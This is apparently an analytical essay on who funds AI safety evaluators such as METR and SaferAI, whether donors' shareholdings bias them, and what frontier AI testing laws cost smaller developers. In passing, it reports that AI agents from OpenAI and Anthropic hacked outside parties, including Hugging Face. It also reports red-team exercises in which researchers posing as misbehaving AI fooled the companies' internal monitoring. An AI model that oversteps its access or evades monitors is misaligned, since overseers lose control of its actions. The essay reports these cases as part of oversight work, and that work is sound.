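Coefficient does not claim that tests are enough. Berger and Oehlsen write that evaluations can identify a risk but that society needs safeguards to reduce it. Their examples of valuable work include SB 53 in California and a bipartisan bill in Congress, which would both require large developers to adopt certain safety practices.

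Critics can find better support elsewhere in the same essay. Berger and Oehlsen write that they often find proposed rules on "smaller-scale harms" to be "overly restrictive", and are typically sceptical of regulation that would do little about the worst risks. They present this as a matter of proportion, and a donor without AI shares could hold the same view. But bias in hiring and bad advice from chatbots would probably count as smaller-scale harms. People who worry mainly about these can see from the essay that Coefficient doesn't share their priorities, so they have reason to doubt that it will pay to turn test results into the remedies they want.

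### Who else would pay

Finally, Berger argues that much of this work would not exist without donors. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for safety research, because they bear the whole cost while everyone, including their competitors, benefits. They also have reasons not to look too hard for faults in their own products. "You don't necessarily want them regulating themselves," Berger told Smith. He argued that philanthropy moves faster than governments, and that without it groups like Redwood Research "clearly would not exist."

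Coefficient has asked others to share the cost. Berger and Oehlsen write that many promising efforts to reduce the worst risks still lack money and the field urgently needs new funders. An organisation that wanted to control the field through its grants would have little reason to invite other funders. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that describes METR and other independent groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. According to the statement, they are struggling to build tests fast enough, read all the safety claims that developers publish and carry out the assessments that companies and governments request.

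Several of METR's supporters, such as the Audacious Project and the Pew Charitable Trusts, are not known mainly for AI, which weakens Berger's claim that few others would pay. Their support helps METR answer the charge that it relies on investor-donors, but it also suggests that the field could manage with less money from those donors. Berger's claim is more convincing for Redwood, which has had a very large grant from Coefficient and does research that few foundations would know how to judge.

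Even when donors are scarce, the money doesn't have to come from philanthropy. Formosa Deportiva reports that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the Brown University computer scientist who had worried about the congressional fellows, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" and that evaluators need a viable business model. The voluntary accord that Trump presented to AI companies in September encourages them to work with an outside evaluator, but it is still unsettled who should pay.

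One way to fund evaluations is a levy on AI companies, like the fees that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges America's national banks to cover the cost of supervising them. An AI company with $65 billion in annual revenue would pay $65 million a year under a 0.1% levy, nearly as much as METR raised in its record six months. The company could not choose its evaluator or withhold the fee after a bad report. Only a legislature could impose such a levy, and Berger's case for philanthropy is strongest in the years before one does.

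Berger also expects regulators to later hire the kind of people donors support now. He sees this as a benefit because a new agency could hire people who are already trained. Critics of the fellows in Congress would object that donors who are also investors had helped choose them.

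## Do the funders' holdings affect what evaluators report?

Kevin Bass accused METR of being lenient with Anthropic because Moskovitz's shares help fund METR. Little in the public record supports the claim about money, but anyone can check the claim about leniency by reading the five reviews of Anthropic's written arguments about risk that METR published between October 2025 and November 2026.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

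Anthropic regularly argues in published reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In February 2026 it said there was a "very low" risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how its own staff used the model.

In May METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey was too small and its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

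METR agreed with Anthropic's rating of the risk as "very low", but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because it had by then tested the model itself, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating any important field of research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found Anthropic's support for the rating inadequate after reviewing the changes Anthropic planned to make in response.

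A suspicious reader could say that METR criticized the company's reasoning but let its conclusion stand, and the conclusion matters more to a company selling a model. The next review followed the same pattern. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed that part of the report in October, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarized the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

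In November METR disagreed with Anthropic about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had written in August that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read both the public report and a private version, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In a separate study of Anthropic's internal data, published the same day, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

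*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. By her reading of the study and of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Cotra used to oversee grants at Open Philanthropy. If people who move from funders to evaluators bring the donors' interests with them, she would have been unlikely to say this a few weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

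It isn't obvious, however, that the finding was bad for shareholders. Investors may like to hear that a company's research has doubled in speed, and Bass argued that alarming coverage of AI raises the value of Anthropic's shares. If both praise and alarm help the donors, no report could ever count against his theory. Findings that make Anthropic look careless are a better test, because shareholders have no use for them. The miscounted survey answer is one. Another came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic early in 2026, playing the part of a misbehaving AI. He or she disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software "with modest effort", as METR (2026) told its supporters in June. (METR added that current models would find this very hard, since monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attack almost at once.)

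### The comparison with OpenAI

If the donors' shares influenced METR, it would probably treat Anthropic more gently than OpenAI, in which those donors have no known stake. METR has run one nearly identical exercise at both companies. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found "a number of novel vulnerabilities", according to METR's *Updates*. METR had described its earlier results at Anthropic as "several novel vulnerabilities". It also broadly accepted both companies' positions when it tested their flagship models before release, GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

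METR's other work on the two companies differs more in subject than in tone. Of the fifteen model evaluations METR lists, seven covered only OpenAI models, three only Anthropic models, and two covered both. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments much more often than OpenAI's. The nearest equivalent for OpenAI is a 2025 review of how the company tested gpt-oss, its open-weight model.

METR and Redwood also investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Claude has hacked outsiders too. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, but later walked the letter back. By early November METR listed no separate investigation of the Claude incidents. OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, and Anthropic may not have. Still, a critic looking for favouritism should examine gaps like this one more closely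 than the wording of individual reviews.

The comparison gives no clear sign that METR favours Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence on whether METR is too gentle with AI companies in general, because METR needs access from both companies compared.

### SaferAI's ratings

The ratings group SaferAI has closer ties to Anthropic than METR does. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* names Tallinn as SaferAI's main funder and describes him as an observer on Anthropic's board. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and gives input on technical projects, including the rating method. According to the essay, SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. The essay gives no amount for Tallinn's support and cites no accounts, so his share of SaferAI's budget is unconfirmed.

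SaferAI scores twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in aviation and nuclear power, and Anthropic consistently comes first. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* also reports three cuts to Anthropic's score, but the scores it gives show only two, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to "the equivalent of" 1.7. The count of three may include the starting score. "The equivalent of" also suggests that SaferAI had changed its scale by the last score, so part of that drop could come from the new method.

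SaferAI's markdowns of Anthropic are evidence against the claim that it exists to flatter the company. But a rating's criteria can favour a company even if the raters apply them strictly. For example, a scheme that gives many points for a detailed written safety policy will favour companies that write long policies, and Anthropic's are longer than most. The Future of Life Institute also ranked Anthropic first, but Tallinn co-founded the institute, so its ranking is weak evidence that SaferAI's criteria are neutral. A ranking by people who have no links to Tallinn and choose their own criteria would be better evidence.

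### What a critical review can prove

A critical review is much stronger evidence against severe bias than against mild bias. If an independent evaluator would report serious faults in half of its reviews, and a fully captured one in only 5%, then one critical review multiplies the odds that the evaluator is independent by ten. But a mild bias might only reduce the rate from 50% to 40%, in which case the same review multiplies the odds by just 1.25. Detecting a difference that small between two companies by counting critical reviews would take nearly 400 reviews of each at the usual statistical standards, and METR has published five on Anthropic's risk arguments.

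So the record is strong evidence against Bass's view of an evaluator that works to benefit its donors' shareholdings, but it is almost no evidence against a slight bias in favor of those holdings.

Even 400 reviews would cover only the questions METR chose to ask. METR studies whether AI models can act without human control, whether they can speed up AI research, and whether they try to defeat tests and monitoring. It doesn't audit Anthropic's treatment of personal data or its market power. METR could therefore be very harsh on the subjects it studies and still leave out those that might hurt Anthropic more. It has worked on much the same questions since its first tests in 2023, so the recent rise in the value of the shares can't explain why it chose them. But METR may have grown, while groups that ask other questions did not, because some donors care about the questions it studies.

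### Dependence on access

METR can look for another donor if one leaves, but only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their tests less rigorous.

METR's own reports show that access to companies brings pressure. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence the public version could include, according to a copy of METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR has admitted making some concessions to stay on good terms with the companies.

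The same thing happened during the Hugging Face investigation, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The two groups then changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

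No donor appears in that account. The pressure METR and Redwood described came from needing to keep developers willing to give evaluators access, and their report was about a company in which their best-known donors have no reported stake.

### The October agreement with Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that embedded evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control". Yet as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. The measures discussed included having company staff watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions,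 and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports.

Anthropic's final terms for METR, announced on 15 October, were much looser. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can make only limited redactions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and METR can publicly dispute redactions as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

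Only METR has all of these rights. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the top tier also get access close to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

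A new evaluator in the lowest tier has a reason to please Anthropic, because Anthropic will read its first report before deciding whether to move it to a higher tier. SecureBio may ignore that incentive, but Anthropic could remove it by stating in advance what an evaluator must do to be promoted.

The terms are also newer than most of METR's published work on the company. For the November study, Anthropic could redact anything it wanted, and it cut heavily from the roughly 100 pages METR submitted. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

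### OpenAI's dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. The dispute began on 1 September, when The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, security staff asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher.

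Balesni said the investigators identified that researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted for the Hugging Face work and later hired. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential material. All three dismissed researchers deny sharing OpenAI's secrets with anyone outside the company. Balesni said that he had OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal before sending it.

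Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier and had opened one sensitive message by mistake.

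OpenAI says the researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders said they had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, and that the decision was not about raising safety concerns. They also said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Using disappearing messages with someone suspected of leaking would worry many employers, but such messages are also a common security habit in Silicon Valley, as Korbak pointed out.

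OpenAI kept working with METR, which published its findings on the company's monitoring system two weeks later, with some redactions by OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni both say that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. If so, there may be damage that is harder to see. In their letter to OpenAI's board, the three asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

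### Measured effects in other fields

Nobody has measured the effect of donors' shareholdings on AI evaluations, but economists and medical researchers have measured similar effects in other fields. The best experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

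Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this for some of the factories, and published the results in 2013. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system for two years. A lottery assigned each of these factories an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors.

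Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them, who checked them and what they earned for accuracy, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

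METR takes no fee from the companies it assesses, but Anthropic and OpenAI still decide whether to give it access. No one routinely repeats its measurements, and the redactions in the November study would prevent outsiders from doing so.

Studies of drugs and medical devices are more likely to favour the product when its manufacturer sponsors them. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that compared manufacturers' studies with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. They also did at least as well on standard quality checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. Companies may sponsor trials of products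 they already expect to work, which could explain some of the difference. It could also come from choices that those checks miss, such as which rival drug to test against and at what dose.

Those choices can strongly affect the results. In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed company-sponsored comparisons of newer antipsychotic drugs and found that 90% favored the sponsor's own drug. Different companies had tested the same pairs of drugs and reached opposite conclusions. An AI evaluator can likewise run an honest test of a question that happens to suit its funders.

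The closest evidence on donors is a 2021 study of American corporate foundations by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues. Shortly after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same proposed federal regulations as the company, and its comments were more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. The companies may have changed the nonprofits' views, or paid groups that already agreed with them to comment. In either case, a regulator who assumed the nonprofit was independent would be misled.

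### How an investor-donor differs from a client

Auditors in Gujarat knew that factory owners could replace them for reporting bad news. Tallinn and Moskovitz don't choose who tests Claude, and they don't commission particular reports. A general grant, unlike a fee, usually pays for several years of work on several companies. A donor who disliked a finding would have to wait for the next grant decision, and the evaluator could look for other money in the meantime. Donors should therefore put much less pressure on evaluators than the factory owners put on auditors.

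Anthropic is so large that even a small stake gives its owner a substantial interest in what evaluators publish. If a damaging report reduced the company's value by 1%, shareholders would lose about $15 billion at the flotation price. An owner of 0.8%, the upper limit of Moskovitz's reported holding, would lose about $120 million, which is more than METR raised in its record six months.

A client's interest is also easy to see. Readers know that a company wants a good report on itself, so they can trust a report less when the company paid for it. They can do the same when a donor owns shares only if they know about the shares.

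### Other ways to pay

A compulsory levy on the industry has precedents in bank supervision and medicine. Since 2005, Italy has made drug companies pay 5% of what they spend on promotion to doctors into a fund that its medicines agency uses for independent research. A voluntary pool gives weaker protection because, although pooling makes it harder for any one contributor to reward a particular result, all of them can still stop paying. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up such a pool, the AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million, with several philanthropists, including Tallinn and Schmidt.

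Assigning evaluators at random would stop developers from choosing their own. Duflo and her colleagues tested random assignment for pollution audits, and Gujarat's regulator later adopted it. In 2010, US senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed a similar system for credit ratings, after agencies had given high ratings to mortgage securities that failed. A public board would have assigned an agency to each new security, so that banks could no longer pick the agency that offered the best rating. The Senate approved the amendment by 64 votes to 35, but Congress replaced it with a study, and banks continued to choose their agencies.

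In 2022, Deborah Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold AI developers to account unless governments paid close attention to how the audit systems were designed. Illinois's new law leaves developers to commission their own auditors. Choosing evaluators by lottery would also require more of them than exist today. Only two or three organisations can test for loss of control, so a lottery would keep choosing the same few, and a ban on working inside two companies at once would leave even fewer available.

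Without any new institution, evaluators could state in each report which large donors own shares in the company under review, and roughly how much. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* objects that no regulator requires this in AI safety, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has called for assessors to disclose their conflicts of interest. But disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosing donors' holdings would therefore work best alongside a rule limiting how much of an evaluator's budget those donors can supply.

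None of these measures would give evaluators access to developers. Gujarat's factories had to admit whichever auditor the lottery assigned, but American AI developers can still refuse evaluators. In September evaluators published a letter setting out their minimum conditions, which were independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. The White House accord of September encourages independent evaluations but does not specify how to carry them out.

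## Do testing laws cost smaller developers more?

Under the laws passed so far, most small AI companies pay nothing for testing. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 put their heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold, but its rules on systemic risk apply only to models trained with a very large amount of computing power. A fixed cost is therefore the greatest burden for companies just above one of these thresholds.

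### What the four laws require

The three state laws share two definitions. A "frontier developer" has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations). A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of any company that controls it or that it controls. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish and follow a frontier safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly tell the state about risks from using models internally. The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

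A frontier developer with less revenue has much lighter duties. With each new model, it must publish basic facts, such as the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to write a framework or publish risk assessments, and the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that employees in California can still sue a smaller frontier developer for retaliating against them.

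New York's original bill was stricter. It covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It would also have barred developers from releasing models they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reported in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", and legislators rewrote it to resemble California's. The rewrite adopted the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final text from the New York State Senate does not ban the release of dangerous models.

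Illinois added the audit that California and New York had dropped. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large companies to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the act and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The ban on financial interests does not mention an auditor's donors, so it would not stop a nonprofit from auditing a company in which the nonprofit's largest donor owned shares.

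Of the four laws, only the European one directly requires developers to evaluate their models. Under *Article 55* of the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must test them by current standards, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, a threshold one-tenth of the American one.

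| Law | Threshold for the main duties | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Companies probably covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework, assess catastrophic risk, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents, a registration duty and a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same five |
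| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus an annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same five |
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 and fines since August 2026 | 10²⁵ operations, whatever the revenue | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Same five, and some smaller developers such as Mistral |

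No government has yet published a list of the companies covered, though New York and Illinois will have to name the large developers that register with them. The table lists the five companies that MultiState named as the RAISE Act's targets. Microsoft and Amazon also train models and easily pass the revenue test, but they generally don't publish how much computing power they use.

The European rules can reach smaller firms such as the French company Mistral. Epoch AI estimated that one of Mistral's 2024 models had crossed the 10²⁵ line, when the company's revenue was far below $500 million. The AI Act encourages simpler ways for small companies to comply but does not exempt them. The compliance site RiskTemplate (2026) gives the same limits on fines as the table, and these limits allow fines that take a larger share of a small company's turnover. A company with a turnover of €50 million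 a year can be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, while one with a turnover of €50 billion can be fined at most 3%.

Most start-ups build on other companies' models, and the laws largely require little of them. California and New York count only the computing power that a company itself has used to train a model. Illinois's definition is looser, but a small company would still fall below the revenue threshold. In Europe, a company that adapts an existing model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, it has to document only its own changes. None of the four laws would therefore require the start-up in the earlier example, which spent $5 million adapting a model for hospitals, to run the $10 million tests.

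### The $10 million test with an exemption

Suppose again that tests cost every developer $10 million a year, but the law now exempts companies with up to $500 million in revenue. The company with $50 million in revenue pays nothing instead of 20% of its revenue. The company with $65 billion still pays about 0.015%. A company just over the limit pays about 2%, roughly 130 times the largest company's share. If its profit margin were 10%, the tests would cost a fifth of its profit.

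The exemption protects start-ups, but medium-sized challengers still pay proportionally more than the incumbents. It also gives companies a reason to keep their sales from passing $500 million. A company that keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales would gain $200,000 by growing from $500 million to $501 million, but would then owe $10 million for tests. It would need $550 million in sales to make as much profit after paying for the tests as it did at $500 million.

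Companies respond to size thresholds in laws. Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that unusually many firms had just under 50. They estimated that the cost of the rules was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have an auditor check their financial controls, but regulators repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that some of these companies invested less and paid more cash to shareholders, apparently to stay below the threshold.

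A fast-growing AI company has less reason to keep its revenue under $500 million. If its revenue doubles every year, it will go from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks, and its investors would lose far more than $10 million if it stopped growing. Splitting in two would not get it under the threshold either, because the laws add up the revenue of companies under common control. Keeping the next model just under 10²⁶ operations would be easier, since a developer plans its computing power in advance.

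A newly covered company may also spend less than $10 million to comply, because the state laws let each developer write its own framework. It could promise fewer tests than Anthropic does, and the Illinois auditor would hold it only to those promises. This makes the laws cheaper for challengers but also weaker.

New York and Illinois add another cost by charging large developers "pro rata" for the regulator's expenses. Neither statute defines how to calculate the shares. If an office cost $12 million a year and six companies split it equally, each would pay $2 million. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.003% for one with $65 billion. If shares were proportional to revenue, every company would pay the same percentage.

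The revenue threshold also lets some well-funded companies avoid the heavier duties. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If it trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, it would have only the lighter duties in all three states. New York's original test, based on spending on computing power, would have been a better way to classify such a company. California's legislators acknowledged the general problem in SB 53, warning that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

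### Cheaper computing and a fixed threshold

A threshold set in computing operations does not change as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $300 million today would cost $30 million in about nine years, and many more companies could afford one.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates how many models will cross the thresholds, based on the total computing power estimated to be available for AI and how developers had divided it among models of different sizes. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ operations and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. The number of companies will be smaller, because one company can release several models a year. But the forecast number of models above any fixed threshold grows faster each year.

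Better training methods let a developer get the same capability from fewer operations, so a dangerous model may fall below a threshold that would once have covered it. A fixed threshold can therefore become too strict for ordinary companies while also missing some capable models. The expert group that advised California on its law accepted this trade-off, calling thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", as quoted in Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*.

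All four laws leave room for changes, but some can be changed faster than others. The European Commission can raise the threshold itself. It can also exempt a model if the developer shows that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and it can add a model that is below the threshold but has a similar impact. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

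If nobody updates the thresholds, the European law poses a greater risk to small companies than the laws in the three states. In those states, a company with little revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations has to publish some basic facts and report accidents. In Europe, a company that crosses 10²⁵ operations takes on all the duties for systemic risk, unless the Commission accepts its argument that the model is less capable.

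### What testing costs beside training

Developers do not usually publish what their evaluations cost, and no Illinois audit has taken place yet, but related work suggests a range of costs. In 2025 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton spent about $40,000 on automated tests of nine models on nine sets of tasks, with more than 21,000 separate runs. A study that pays people to attempt laboratory work with and without a chatbot costs far more, as does a close examination of a company's internal data.

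The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires some listed companies to have an outside auditor check their financial controls. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, estimated that exempting a smaller company from this audit would save it about $210,000 a year. An AI audit needs rarer skills, but even at ten times the price it would cost about $2 million.

METR's finances suggest how much testing could cost a developer at the high end. The $13.6 million METR received in 2024 supported both its tests of several companies' models and its own research. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). A single developer that spent $10 million a year on evaluations would be spending about three-quarters of what METR received in 2024 for all its work.

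Training costs much more. Using a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI, the European Commission said a model at the 10²⁵ line would cost tens of millions of euros to train. At the same prices, a model at the American line would cost ten times as much, or hundreds of millions. Ben Cottier and colleagues found in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had more than doubled every year since 2016. The final run is only part of the expense, because developers also try many ideas that fail. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and training in 2024.

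For a company that wants to build a frontier model, training is a far larger barrier than testing. A $10 million testing programme would add about 3% to the cost of a $300 million training run, and a smaller percentage if researchers' pay and failed experiments were included in the development cost. The same programme would add about a quarter to the cost of a model that only just reached the European threshold, which might cost perhaps €40 million to train. Testing costs matter most for models near the threshold, which is another reason why the Commission should keep it up to date.

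Delay could cost developers more than the tests, but none of the four laws makes them wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a model. The American laws let developers publish their risk summaries on the day of release. In Europe, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and they can comply by following the Code of Practice. The critics' concern that evaluators will act as gatekeepers therefore applies to future laws.

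A shortage of auditors is a more immediate problem. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. An earlier version of SB 53 would have delayed audits until 2030 for the same reason, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If there are still too few auditors in 2028, OpenAI and Google can outbid a newly covered company for their time. But the supply may grow, since large firms such as Accenture are entering the field and California recently created a state registry for AI auditors.

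Complying with the laws of several states doesn't have to cost several times as much as complying with one. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are so similar that they amount to a national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer can write one framework for all three and report every incident within 72 hours, which also meets California's 15-day limit. It would still have to register separately in New York and Illinois and pay both regulators.

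### What happened under the EU's data protection law

The best-known evidence that regulation can hurt small technology companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce in May 2018. For their 2022 paper, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half.

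Many of the apps that left had few users, so the loss of new apps may matter more. Nobody can predict which app will succeed, and some that developers never launched would have become popular. Using a model of the market, Janssen and her colleagues estimated that the law would reduce the total use of apps, and the benefit consumers get from them, by about a third in the long run. The study relies mainly on the timing of the changes, so anything else that affected the store in the same months could explain part of the fall. It also doesn't estimate the value of the privacy people gained.

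For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained most of the extra share.

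The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018 but lasted longer in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. This supports the theory that a rule can help large companies, at least for a time, by burdening their smaller rivals.

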